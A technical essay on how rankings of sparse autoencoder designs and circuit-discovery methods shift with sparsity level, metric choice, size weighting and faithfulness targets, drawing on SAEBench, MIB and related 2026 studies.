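Some rankings change with the metric even when L0 is fixed. Gated SAEs recover more loss than P-anneal SAEs but suffer more absorption. At an L0 of 80, BatchTopK beats Matryoshka on reconstruction but loses to it on five other metrics. Matching sparsity more carefully won't settle these disagreements, because which metric matters depends on what the SAE is for.

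The Matryoshka result makes sense given how absorption works. An ordinary SAE can lower its L0 by keeping the "animal" latent off whenever the "bird" latent fires. In a Matryoshka SAE, the early latents have to reconstruct the activations without the "bird" latent, so "animal" has to fire on birds too. The design therefore loses some of the reduction in L0 that a sparsity limit rewards. This may also be why its lead often disappears above an L0 of 200. When many latents can be active, keeping the general latent off benefits other designs less, and absorption does fall as L0 rises.

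Between sparsity levels of 40 and 200, hierarchical designs lead by large margins, including 30–40% on SCR and absorption. The lead grows with dictionary size, because most designs get worse at disentanglement as latents are added, while Matryoshka generally improves. However, the SCR advantage does not appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a small model represents professions and similar concepts too weakly for the test to work. That is plausible, but the result then depends mainly on one model. Two of the five leads are also on SCR and TPP, which Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, judged unfit for evaluating SAEs. The other three, on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing, still make a respectable case.

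ReLU's win on 1-sparse probing is much weaker. It appears only for the 65,000-latent dictionaries at an L0 above the usual range, and the probing scores of all designs are close together. It is better treated as a reason not to assume that the worst design at low L0 is the worst at every L0.

### Interpretability and steering

A researcher may want to use an SAE to steer a model rather than interpret it. Steering means adding a latent's direction to the model's activations as it generates text, for example to make it talk about cake. If the most interpretable SAEs were also the best for steering, one ranking would serve both purposes.

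Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested this with 90 SAEs, covering three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B), five designs (the SAEBench list without P-anneal and Matryoshka) and six L0 levels from about 50 to 820. They measured interpretability with SAEBench's automated score, averaged over 100 latents per SAE. For steering, a language model gave the steered text three ratings, each from 0 to 2, for whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them gives zero.

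To compare the two rankings, they used Kendall's τ_b. Take every pair of SAEs and check whether the one with the higher interpretability score also has the higher steering score. Then

τ_b = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / √(P₁ × P₂)

where P₁ is the number of pairs whose interpretability scores differ and P₂ is the number whose steering scores differ. When there are no ties, both equal the total number of pairs, and τ_b is simply the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. If four SAEs rank W, X, Y, Z on interpretability and X, W, Y, Z on steering, five of the six pairs agree and τ_b is 4/6, or 0.67.

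Across all 90 SAEs, τ_b was 0.30. About 65% of pairs agreed, where chance would give 50%. The agreement was stronger at low L0:

| L0 | τ_b | Agreeing pairs (of 105) | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 81 | 0.16 to 0.87 | 0.003 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 71 | 0.00 to 0.63 | 0.07 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 62 | −0.25 to 0.55 | 0.38 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 62 | −0.16 to 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 520 | −0.22 | 41 | −0.59 to 0.16 | 0.28 |
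| 820 | −0.05 | 50 | −0.44 to 0.38 | 0.85 |

(The counts of agreeing pairs follow from τ_b if there are no ties. The p-value is how often randomly shuffled steering scores would give a τ_b at least this far from zero.)

The data support the claim that more interpretable SAEs steer better at low L0, but not the claim that they steer worse at high L0. Each level has only 15 SAEs, and the negative values at L0 of 520 and 820 are not statistically significant, so they are compatible with no relation. The evidence that the relation weakens as L0 rises is somewhat better. If interpretability and steering were unrelated, τ_b for 15 SAEs would have a standard deviation of about 0.19, and the difference between two such values would have a standard deviation of about 0.27. The observed drop, from 0.54 to −0.22, is 0.76. But this compares the highest of six values with the lowest, and SAEs trained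 on the same model are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than this calculation suggests.

These values are also hard to read as comparisons between designs. The 15 SAEs at each level are five designs on each of three models, so only 30 of the 105 pairs compare two designs on the same model. The other 75 compare SAEs built for different models. If one model's SAEs were both easier to describe and easier to steer than another's, τ_b would rise regardless of how the designs compared. It could reach 0.43 even if the two rankings were exactly opposite within every model. A researcher choosing a design for one model would need τ_b within that model at each L0, but these data provide only five SAEs and ten pairs for that, too few to conclude much from.

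Wang and colleagues also tested whether the agreement was weak because many latents do not steer at all. They amplified one latent at a time, measured how much the model's confidence in its next word changed, and kept the latents with large changes. Average steering scores more than doubled on all three models. But τ_b between interpretability and the new steering scores was only 0.08 (p = 0.26), and it was not significant at any of the six L0 levels. Keeping the most interpretable tenth of latents instead lowered steering scores by 35% on Gemma-2-2B and 19% on Gemma-2-9B, and raised them by 10% on Qwen.

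The selection step also reorders the designs. On Gemma-2-2B, averaged over L0, ReLU and TopK tie for the best steering score before selection (0.142), with BatchTopK third (0.133). After selection, BatchTopK is far ahead at 0.516 and ReLU is fourth at 0.280. On Gemma-2-9B, the winner after selection is unclear because BatchTopK's score is 0.353 in one of the paper's charts and 0.424 in another, while ReLU's is 0.393. So a claim that one design steers better than another has to specify how the latents were chosen as well as the sparsity level.

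### Comparisons from 2026

The true features of a real language model are unknown, so SAEBench can only use indirect tests. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) avoided this problem in *SynthSAEBench* by building artificial activations from 16,384 known features. Some features are correlated, and some form hierarchies in which a specific feature can fire only when a more general one does. They trained five designs (ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit) at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds at each level. Matching Pursuit picks latents one at a time, choosing whichever best fits what the earlier ones left unexplained.

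They could then directly measure how closely each latent's direction matches a true feature and how reliably the latent fires when that feature is present. Matryoshka did best on both measures despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit reconstructed best but did poorly on both measures. JumpReLU and BatchTopK were close throughout. This confirms the most important disagreement in SAEBench, where the design with the most faithful latents was also not the one that reconstructed best.

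Matching Pursuit also shows that better reconstruction doesn't always mean more accurate features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the same features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, Matching Pursuit's reconstruction improved but its match to the true features got worse. It was apparently using accidental overlaps between directions to fit the activations. In a ranking by error at fixed L0, this would count in its favor.

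Matryoshka's scores dropped at the lowest L0 values, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute mostly to latents that never fire. Adding a term to the training loss reduced the number of these dead latents but did not eliminate them. Matryoshka kept its lead on latent quality, and Matching Pursuit kept its lead on reconstruction, under different correlations, hierarchies and firing rates. When the strengths of the true features varied a lot, however, plain ReLU SAEs matched the true directions best.

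These L0 values are not directly comparable to SAEBench's. The artificial data have 34 active features on average, so an L0 of 15 to 45 ranges from less than half the true number to about a third above it. Nobody knows the true number for Gemma-2-2B, and it may be above 45.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, appear at first to overturn the SAEBench order. They evaluated over 600 SAEs, including SAEBench's own, with a stricter interpretability test. The judge sees a description of a latent and three passages on which it fires weakly, moderately and strongly, and has to put them in the right order. Guessing would succeed one time in six. They split each SAE's latents into quarters by dominance, the average share of total activation that a latent supplies:

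| Design | Most dominant quarter | Second | Third | Least dominant quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-anneal | 67.1% | 67.4% | 71.0% | 72.3% |
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | 65.2% | 67.1% | 69.9% |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | 64.5% | 65.8% | 66.5% |
| TopK | 59.2% | 64.4% | 64.0% | 64.6% |
| ReLU | 60.5% | 60.8% | 61.9% | 62.1% |
| Gated | 60.8% | 57.8% | 58.9% | 60.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | 58.0% | 56.9% | 58.0% |

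P-anneal ranks first in every quarter but sixth of seven on reconstruction at low L0. Averaging the quarters gives a ranking that agrees with SAEBench's low-L0 reconstruction ranking on 10 of 21 pairs (τ_b = −0.05), so the two are essentially unrelated.

However, Zhang and Wang did not match L0 across designs. They note that their default settings gave Gated and JumpReLU SAEs a high L0, and SAEBench found that a lower L0 often improves interpretability. The poor results for those two designs may therefore reflect sparsity more than design, and P-anneal's lead could have a similar cause. The table gives good reason to study P-anneal further, but it does not show that P-anneal performs best at any given L0.

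Gated beats TopK in the most dominant quarter of latents, 60.8% to 59.2%, but loses in the other three. An evaluator who focuses on the latents that carry most of the activation would rank Gated higher, while one who counts every latent equally would prefer TopK. Zhang and Wang argue for paying more attention to dominant latents, since misreading one distorts a larger part of the explanation. They also found that dominance tends to rise as L0 falls. In GPT-2 Small SAEs, this happened in 17 of 18 combinations of design and dictionary size. A lower L0 therefore changes how much each latent matters as well as how many are active, which is another reason to match L0 before comparing designs.

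### Why sweep L0, and why not one score?

Karvonen and colleagues advise comparing designs across sparsity levels because many metrics vary with L0 regardless of design. TPP and RAVEL scores tend to be best above an L0 of 400, while sparse probing and SCR scores often peak at moderate values. If a new design is tested at an L0 of 400 and its baseline at 80, the new design may score higher on TPP merely because it is less sparse. Testing the baseline across a range of L0 values that includes 400 allows a comparison at equal sparsity.

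Their recommended range of 20 to 200 is itself an admissible class, and it happens to suit Matryoshka, whose lead often ends at 200. They defend the range by citing earlier work that found the most interpretable latents there. That is a reasonable defence for someone who wants to read latents, but less so for someone who wants to edit facts, given where RAVEL scores peak. (If only one L0 is correct for a given set of activations, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argued in *Sparse but Wrong*, most of any such range is beside the point.)

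SAEBench gives no overall score. Karvonen and colleagues argue that users want different things, that the metrics differ in scale and noise, and that any weights would be arbitrary and could hide important trade-offs. The same objection applies to an unexplained λ, which weights two terms rather than eight metrics. Researchers would also be tempted to tune their designs to a single score, which would not show whether a design had improved in interpretability or only in reconstruction.

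But people who use SAEs still have to pick one, and without a combined score they will weigh the metrics informally. Even saying that Matryoshka leads on "5 of 8 metrics" combines the metrics into a score with equal weights. Four of the eight metrics concern disentanglement and only one concerns reconstruction, so disentanglement gets four times the weight of reconstruction. Matryoshka's lead looks far less decisive when counted by capability, because it leads on concept detection and most of disentanglement but not on interpretability or reconstruction.

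Some combinations also have a good rationale. The steering score that Wang and colleagues used combines three ratings so that text gets no credit if it is fluent but ignores the concept, or if it is about the concept but unreadable. Anyone who wants usable output has reason to accept that rule.

An evaluator can compromise by testing a range of weights, as with λ. Suppose Matryoshka scores 0.4 on reconstruction and 0.8 on disentanglement, and BatchTopK scores 0.7 and 0.6 (these numbers are invented). If reconstruction gets a weight of w and disentanglement gets the rest, the totals are 0.8 − 0.4w and 0.6 + 0.1w, which are equal at w = 0.4. Users who all put w between 0.1 and 0.3 can agree on Matryoshka without agreeing on a weight, because its total is higher at both ends of the range and therefore throughout it. As with λ, the weights depend on the units, so the evaluator must first decide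 how much loss recovered is worth one point.

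## Rankings of circuits across sizes and thresholds

Most circuit methods score every edge in the network, and a researcher then decides how many of the top-scoring edges to keep. Each choice gives a different circuit, so comparing two methods means comparing two curves of faithfulness against size.

### Scoring edges and making the cut

The direct way to score an edge is to ablate it and see how much the task measure m changes. In GPT-2 Small that takes 32,491 separate tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the changes together. For an edge from component u to component v,

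score = (u's output on the original prompt − u's output on the counterfactual prompt) × gradient of m with respect to v's input

The gradient is the rate at which m changes as v's input changes. If u's output differs by 2 between the prompts and the gradient is 0.3, ablating the edge should lower m by about 0.6. Elimadi notes that the whole calculation needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

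The estimate assumes that m changes at a constant rate, which is often false. EAP-IG (integrated gradients) therefore averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts. The EAP-IG-inputs variant takes those steps in the network's input. NAP and NAP-IG apply the same ideas to whole nodes.

An edge's score is positive if the edge supports the right answer and negative if it works against it. A researcher can rank edges by signed score, which puts the most helpful edges first, or by magnitude, which puts the most influential edges first, whether they help or hurt.

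Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, argue that choosing edges, as distinct from scoring them, has had too little attention. The MIB benchmark uses a greedy algorithm that starts at the output and works backwards, adding the highest-ranked edges that feed components already in the circuit. They replaced it with integer linear programming, which finds the connected circuit with the highest total score for a given number of edges. In early experiments this did much better than the greedy algorithm at maximising the total score, but the circuits were hardly more faithful, so the total is evidently only a rough guide to what a circuit does on its own. The scores are also noisy. When they rescored GPT-2 Small on ten resamples of the indirect object data, about 9% of the edges with nonzero scores changed sign.

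Even with perfect scores, researchers would still have to choose how many edges to keep, and that choice can decide the ranking. In Elimadi's comparison of a standard and an adversarially trained GPT-2 Small, the best 512 edges recover 73% of the behaviour in the standard network and 61% in the adversarially trained one. With 1,000 edges, the order reverses, to 87% and 91%. A researcher who tested only one of these sizes would miss the reversal.

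### What an average over sizes weights

Mueller and colleagues summarise faithfulness across their ten circuit sizes in two numbers, which avoids picking one size. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best.

An area computed from ten points is a weighted sum of their values. Under the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines, each point's weight is half the distance between its two neighbours. The point at 50% of edges has neighbours at 20% and 100%, so its weight is (100 − 20)/2, or 40 percentage points. The weight of each end point is half the distance to its only neighbour.

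The table shows each size's share of the total weight, first on a linear axis and then on a logarithmic one, where equal distances represent equal ratios. The last two columns show invented faithfulness curves for two methods, Early and Late.

| Size (% of edges) | Weight, linear axis | Weight, log axis | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05% | 5.0% | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 11.7% | 0.20 | 0.00 |
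| 0.5 | 0.4% | 11.7% | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.8% | 10.0% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 11.7% | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 4.0% | 11.7% | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 7.5% | 10.0% | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 20.0% | 11.7% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 40.0% | 11.7% | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 25.0% | 5.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the linear axis, the three sizes from 20% upwards carry 85% of the weight. The four sizes up to 1% together carry 1.4%, although those are the circuits that a person might read. (In the GPT-2 Small graph, a 50% circuit has over 16,000 edges.) A quarter of the weight goes to the full network, where every method ties because faithfulness is 1 by definition.

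MIB's published scores fit these linear weights. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the calculation only as a Riemann sum, which could mean any of several rules. If a random circuit recovered nothing until it contained the whole network, its CMD on a linear axis would be 0.749 under the trapezoid rule, 0.999 using each interval's left-hand point, and 0.499 using the right-hand point. Arad and colleagues report values between 0.68 and 0.75 for random circuits on the benchmark's language models, which are closest to the trapezoid result.

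Weights this uneven can produce odd CMD rankings. A method whose circuits recover nothing with up to 1% of edges and everything with 2% or more has a CMD of 0.014, better than the best score of 0.02 that Arad and colleagues list for GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. A method that is perfect up to 10% of edges but off by 0.05 at 20% and 50% gets a worse score, 0.03. Most people looking for a small circuit would strongly prefer the second method.

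In practice the imbalance may be milder than the weights alone would imply, because the scores of good methods tend to converge as circuits grow, and a size where two methods tie adds nothing to the gap between them, whatever its weight. But when two curves cross, the weights determine which method ranks higher. Early leads up to 5% of edges, and Late leads from 10% to 50%. On the linear axis, Late wins with an area of 0.94 to Early's 0.86. On the log axis, with the area divided by the length of the axis, Early wins with 0.63 to Late's 0.52.

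Both linear and logarithmic size axes can be defended. A linear axis gives equal weight to equal numbers of edges, while a log axis gives equal weight to each doubling in size. Someone who wants to understand a circuit has more reason to use the log axis, because adding 100 edges to a circuit of 100 changes the work of understanding it far more than adding 100 to a circuit of 16,000. *Area under curve*, a documentation page for the auto_circuit software library, describes a function with one switch for a logarithmic size axis and another for a logarithmic score axis. Two researchers could therefore compute the "area under the curve" from identical measurements with different settings and rank the methods differently.

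The dominance argument for λ also applies to size weights. If one method is at least as faithful as another at every size, its CPR is at least as high under any non-negative weights. But if their faithfulness curves cross, putting all the weight on a size where the lower-ranked method is more faithful reverses the ranking.

Allowing fewer sets of weights can make more pairs of methods rank the same way under all of them. Suppose a researcher requires only that no size get more weight than a smaller size. Any such set of weights is a mixture of simpler ones, each of which weights the k smallest sizes equally and ignores the rest. One method therefore leads under all of them exactly when its running total of faithfulness, starting from the smallest size, is never behind the other's. The running total of Early's lead over Late is 0.10, 0.30, 0.60, 1.00, 1.30, 1.35, 1.30, 1.15, 1.00 and 1.00,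 so Early ranks above Late under all these weights even though the curves cross. MIB's weights fall outside this class because they rise steeply with size.

### Thresholds from 70% to 95%

Researchers can also use the same curves to compare how many edges each candidate needs to reach a required faithfulness. If one candidate's curve is never below another's, that candidate reaches every faithfulness target with no more edges than the other. If the curves cross, which candidate needs fewer edges depends on the target.

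Elimadi's study is a good test because it is about circuit size. Many researchers take clean SAE results as a sign that a network will be easy to reverse-engineer. To find out whether a network with simpler activations also has smaller circuits, Elimadi used adversarial training to simplify the activations while keeping task performance the same.

Elimadi trained the standard and adversarially trained networks on the same billion tokens in the same order. For the adversarially trained network, half the loss came from inputs that an attack had altered. The attack took ten gradient steps to find a small change in the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens) that made the network predict badly. After training, the same kind of attack raised the standard network's loss by 1.64 and the adversarially trained network's by 0.36. On indirect object identification, the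 standard network was 99.6% accurate and the adversarially trained network was 99.4% accurate.

The adversarially trained network had simpler activations than the standard network. An SAE of the same size and sparsity reconstructed them with 2.7% less error, and 1,196 latents were active at the task's relevant positions, compared with 1,612.

Elimadi scored every edge with EAP-IG on 200 prompts, then built circuits of 16 sizes, from a single edge to the full graph, by keeping the edges with the largest scores in magnitude. Elimadi recorded the smallest size that reached each target, and repeated the procedure on a second pair of networks trained on a different body of text, FineWeb.

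| Required faithfulness | Standard | Adversarial | Standard, FineWeb | Adversarial, FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 512 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |

The reversal described earlier does not appear in the FineWeb pair, where the adversarially trained network doesn't need more edges than the standard network at any target. Elimadi also trained networks with other attack settings. Four of the six networks in the main series, including the one in the table, passed a check that their robustness was genuine. At the 70% target, three of those four need more edges than the standard network, and the fourth needs the same number. All four need fewer at 90% and 95%.

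The advantage at high faithfulness persists across training settings and on a second corpus, but the reversal at 70% appears in only some of these cases. One network that failed the robustness check is an exception even within Elimadi's preferred range. It needs 2,000 edges at 85%, where the standard network needs 1,000, but it needs fewer edges than the standard network at 90%.

The exact ratios are less reliable than the direction of the difference. The standard network reaches 0.89 with 2,000 edges and 0.90 with 4,000, so lowering the target from 90% to 89% would halve its circuit and cut the gap from fourfold to twofold. At the 95% target, the adversarially trained network reaches 0.97 with 2,000 edges, but falls to 0.92 with 4,000 and recovers to 0.98 with 8,000. If a circuit counts only when all the larger ones tested also meet the target, that network needs 8,000 edges instead of 2,000.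 This is still fewer than the standard network's 16,000, but the gap shrinks from eightfold to twofold.

Elimadi also reports the area under each faithfulness curve on a log axis, which is higher for the standard network (0.87) than for the adversarially trained one (0.60). These areas are not divided by the length of the axis, so a perfect curve would score about 10.4. Applying the trapezoid rule to the published points on a linear axis, and dividing by its length, reverses the order, giving about 0.944 for the standard network and 0.964 for the adversarially trained one. The reversal constructed above with Early and Late therefore also occurs in real data.

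The standard network's lead on the log axis comes entirely from circuits of at most 512 edges. None of these circuits recovers more than 73% of the behaviour, and most of those below 128 edges do worse than the fully ablated network. Elimadi suggests that they do worse probably because ranking by magnitude includes edges that work against the answer. Above 512 edges, the adversarially trained network has the larger area on the log axis as well, by 3.86 to 3.75.

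A log axis has no zero, so the comparison also depends on where one chooses to start it. The standard network leads by 3.62 to 3.47 if the area starts at 32 edges, about MIB's smallest size, but the adversarially trained network leads by 4.14 to 4.11 if it starts at 256 edges. Elimadi does not treat the area as a measure of circuit size, which seems right because much of the area comes from subgraphs that do not perform the task.

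The selection rule matters here too. To check whether disconnected edges were distorting the results, Elimadi rebuilt the circuits with a greedy rule that keeps them connected. This raised the log-axis area for EAP-IG on the indirect object task by 0.81, three times the gap between the two networks.

### The same sizes with a different target

CPR and CMD use the same sizes and weights, so the size penalty cannot explain any difference in how they rank two methods. They differ in how they score faithfulness above 1, which can occur because a circuit that leaves out components working against the right answer may favor that answer more strongly than the full network does. This improves the circuit's CPR score but worsens its CMD score, because CMD penalizes any departure from the network.

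For example, if one method has a faithfulness of 1.5 at every size below 100% and another has 0.9, the first has the better CPR (1.37 versus 0.92) and the second has the better CMD (0.07 versus 0.37). For a fixed set of circuits, the two rankings can differ only if faithfulness exceeds 1 somewhere. Otherwise CMD equals the width of the axis minus CPR, so both metrics give the same ranking.

Mueller and colleagues intend CPR for finding the parts of a network that help it do a task well, and CMD for explaining what the network does, including its mistakes. Only CMD measures error in the sense used here for explanations, which is distance from the network.

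In the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, an open competition based on MIB, some circuit methods rank differently on CPR, where higher is better, than on CMD, where lower is better. Three teams submitted eight methods, and Arad and colleagues scored them on private test data alongside the benchmark's own baselines. For multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1 8B, they list a CPR of 1.87 for NAP-IG and 1.05 for EAP-IG-inputs. But NAP-IG does worse on CMD, with a score of 0.33 from Mueller and colleagues against 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs. One of the submitted methods also beats EAP-IG-inputs on CPR, by 1.22 to 1.05, and loses to it on CMD, by 0.45 to 0.14.

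The CPR and CMD reported for NAP-IG cannot both describe the same circuits. CPR is the area under a curve, and CMD is the area between that curve and a flat line at 1, so CMD must be at least as large as the difference between CPR and 1. A CPR of 1.87 therefore implies a CMD of at least 0.87, but the reported CMD is 0.33. The mismatch is larger for EAP-IG-inputs on indirect object identification with Gemma-2 2B, where the CPR of 3.20 implies a CMD of at least 2.20, but the reported CMD is 0.04.

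The explanation, from Nikankin and colleagues, is that MIB's implementation ranks edges by signed score when it computes CPR and by magnitude when it computes CMD. Changing the target therefore changes both which circuits are tested and how they are judged. This is refitting in the sense used earlier, because the importance scores stay fixed but circuits are selected from them separately for each target.

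The same thing happens when researchers try to improve the selection stage. Nikankin and colleagues discarded edges whose scores lacked a consistent sign across resamples. For Qwen-2.5 0.5B on indirect object identification, this raised CPR from 2.26 to 2.62 on validation data but worsened CMD from 0.03 to 0.28. They recommended one combination of selection methods for CPR and another for CMD.

The simplicity penalty causes none of these reversals. A researcher who wants to know which parts of Llama help with multiple-choice questions can use the CPR ranking, and one who wants to explain Llama's answers can use the CMD ranking, without contradiction. It would be a mistake to report that NAP-IG finds better circuits without stating the target.

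The NAP-IG case is also a poor basis for a general claim about the method. Arad and colleagues list its CPR for 11 combinations of model and task. It beats EAP-IG-inputs in two of them, ties in one and loses in eight. The private test set for multiple-choice questions has only 50 items.

### Splitting the curve by right and wrong answers

CMD is supposed to reward circuits that reproduce a network's failures, but averaging over prompts can hide those failures. Suppose a network's margin for the right answer is 4 on one prompt and −1 on another, so it gets the second one wrong. A circuit with margins of 2 and 1 has the same average, 1.5, and therefore a faithfulness of 1. But it answers both prompts correctly, so it does not explain the network's error.

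*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring correct agreement and error agreement separately at every circuit size. Correct agreement is how often the circuit gives the network's answer on prompts the network gets right. Error agreement is how often the circuit gives the network's wrong answer on prompts the network gets wrong. A circuit that always answered correctly would score 100% on correct agreement and 0% on error agreement.

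One test used mean ablation on four circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. Researchers had built one of them, a well-known circuit, by hand, and three automated methods produced the others. The circuits matched the network's answers on 97.3% to 99.5% of the inputs it got right and 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The task has only two possible answers, so random guessing would match about half of the network's errors, more than any of the four circuits did. The handmade circuit has a faithfulness of 0.956 and reproduces 15.2% of the errors.

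The small number of mistakes this network makes on the task does not fully explain the result. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2 2B gets 38% of the discovery examples wrong, yet its circuit at 1% of edges reproduces 80.3% of the right answers and only 54.4% of the wrong ones.

A better explanation for part of the gap is that the network tends to make errors by small margins, so any small disturbance can flip them. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers that the network gave by a similar margin. For Llama-3.1 8B on ARC-Challenge at 2% of edges, this matching lowered agreement on correct answers from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% agreement on errors, so in that case the circuit was not especially bad at reproducing errors. For Gemma on the easier ARC questions, gaps of 15 to 21 percentage points remained at 5%, 10% and 20% of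 edges. Gaps also remained for every indirect object circuit they tested.

Separating the prompts a network gets right from those it gets wrong matters for size penalties because adding the edges or nodes that produce errors may barely raise average agreement. Zhang and colleagues added 63 attention heads at particular token positions to the handmade circuit. On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the network got wrong, the circuit's agreement with the network rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on the errors and fell by 0.41 percentage points on the correct answers. Since errors make up less than 1% of the prompts, overall agreement rose by only about 0.12 points. Any ordinary size penalty for 63 additions would outweigh that gain, although the added heads account for most of the errors that the smaller circuit misses.

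Error agreement can also rise for uninteresting reasons. Zhang and colleagues found that simply shifting the output towards the wrong name reproduced at least as many errors as some of their other attempts to recover them. They consider reproducing errors necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

Reporting the two rates separately can also show a reversal that a single score would hide. In another of their tasks, a small network predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. Under mean ablation, a handmade circuit of eight heads has a correct agreement of 77.1% and an error agreement of 35.8%. A circuit of 500 edges found with EAP-IG has 65.6% and 69.4%. If error agreement has weight w and correct agreement has weight 1 − w, the handmade circuit scores 77.1 − 41.3w and the EAP-IG circuit scores 65.6 + 3.8w. The handmade circuit therefore ranks higher only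 when w is below about 0.25.

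## When a stable ranking is wrong

A ranking can hold under every penalty in the admissible class and still put the wrong explanation first. If those penalties all favour the same wrong explanation, checking more of them won't reveal the error.

The clearest case occurs when SAEs have too few active latents. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value and that, below it, the SAE with less error can have the worse latents. Researchers, however, usually treat L0 as a free choice and assume that the design with less error at a given L0 is better.

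### The argument for a true L0

Their argument has five steps:

1. A network's activations are sums of feature directions from a definite set, with only a few features active at a time.
2. The average number of active features is therefore a fact about the network and its inputs. This is the true L0.
3. An SAE with a lower L0 must sometimes leave an active feature without an active latent.
4. When that happens, the SAE has less error if a latent that does fire contains some of the missing feature.
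5. Training minimises error, so it produces latents that mix features.

The first step is an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. The fourth step needs a proof, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso illustrate that step with two features at right angles, each with a strength of 1. The first feature appears alone on 40% of inputs, both appear on another 40%, and neither appears on the rest. Only one latent can fire at a time. A latent that matches the first feature exactly has no error when that feature is alone and an error of 1 when both are present, which averages 0.40 over all inputs. A latent made of 0.6 parts of the first feature and 0.4 parts of the second has errors of 0.31 and 0.08 in those two cases, which averages 0.15.

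Mixing also reduces the average error when the features rarely occur together. Suppose a latent for the first feature takes on a small fraction ε of the second. The error falls by about 2ε when both features are present and rises by only about ε² when the first is alone. With ε = 0.1, it falls from 1 to 0.80 when both are present and rises from 0 to 0.01 when the first is alone. This mixture therefore reduces the average error if the features occur together more than a twentieth as often as the first occurs alone, and a smaller ε reduces it at even lower rates. So the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, which is why the five-feature SAE described earlier moved away from the correct solution when its L0 was slightly too low.

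The proof leaves out the bias terms of trained SAEs, however, and does not fully describe their behavior. It implies that any two features that ever compete for a latent will mix positively, but in the five-feature experiments, uncorrelated features did not mix, and features that tended to exclude each other mixed negatively. The biases probably explain the difference, because a constant term can supply the average amount of a missing feature, so mixing helps only when the features are correlated. Negative mixing could be widespread in language models, since most concepts are unrelated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the hypothetical example of a latent for French poetry with a negative Harry Potter component.

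### A test with fifty known features

To test the argument on a larger scale, they built artificial activations from 50 features at right angles to each other, with random correlations and an average of 11 active at once. Each SAE had 50 latents, enough for one per feature. They compared the trained SAEs with a correct SAE whose latents they set equal to the true features.

At an L0 of 11, training recovered the true features. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73 and the correct SAE had 4.88, although every latent in the trained SAE was a mixture of features. The trained SAE also had lower error at the other L0 values below 11. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a forum post, reports the same pattern with 20 features and a true L0 of about 5. At an L0 of 4, an SAE trained at that L0 had an error of 0.42, while a correct SAE cut from 5 active latents to 4 had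 0.53.

The 50-feature comparison combines refitting with rescoring. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a new SAE at each L0, but kept the correct dictionary fixed and changed only how many of its latents could fire. This compares training methods fairly, because a perfect method would return the correct dictionary at every L0.

The correct dictionary's best score would also lose to or tie with ordinary training's at every λ. At each L0 below 11, ordinary training gives less error. At 11 the two methods agree, and firing more latents barely reduces the correct dictionary's error, because it already reconstructs the data. A researcher who swept λ from zero to infinity would therefore find a robust ranking and discard the correct dictionary.

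Counting how many sparsity levels agree does not help either. Suppose an evaluator compares the two methods at L0 values of 2, 5, 8 and 11, where only 11 is correct, and ordinary training wins at the first three. If some other design won only at 11, its lead would not be a penalty artefact, though it would look like one, because there would be an independent reason to prefer that L0.

A stable result can also be correct. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU SAEs on the same data, a wide range of values for the penalty λ gave an L0 close to 11, which was the right value. They could tell only because they had chosen the features themselves.

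If L0 is instead above the true value, the SAE has several ways to reconstruct the data, and training may settle on a wrong one. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, whereas at 5 all of them mixed features. SAEs that started at an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 recovered the true features, but those that started at 2 and went up to 11 kept many wrong ones. A researcher who suspects that L0 is too low therefore has to retrain the SAE from scratch, or at least not rely on raising L0 late in training.

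### Absorption and hedging

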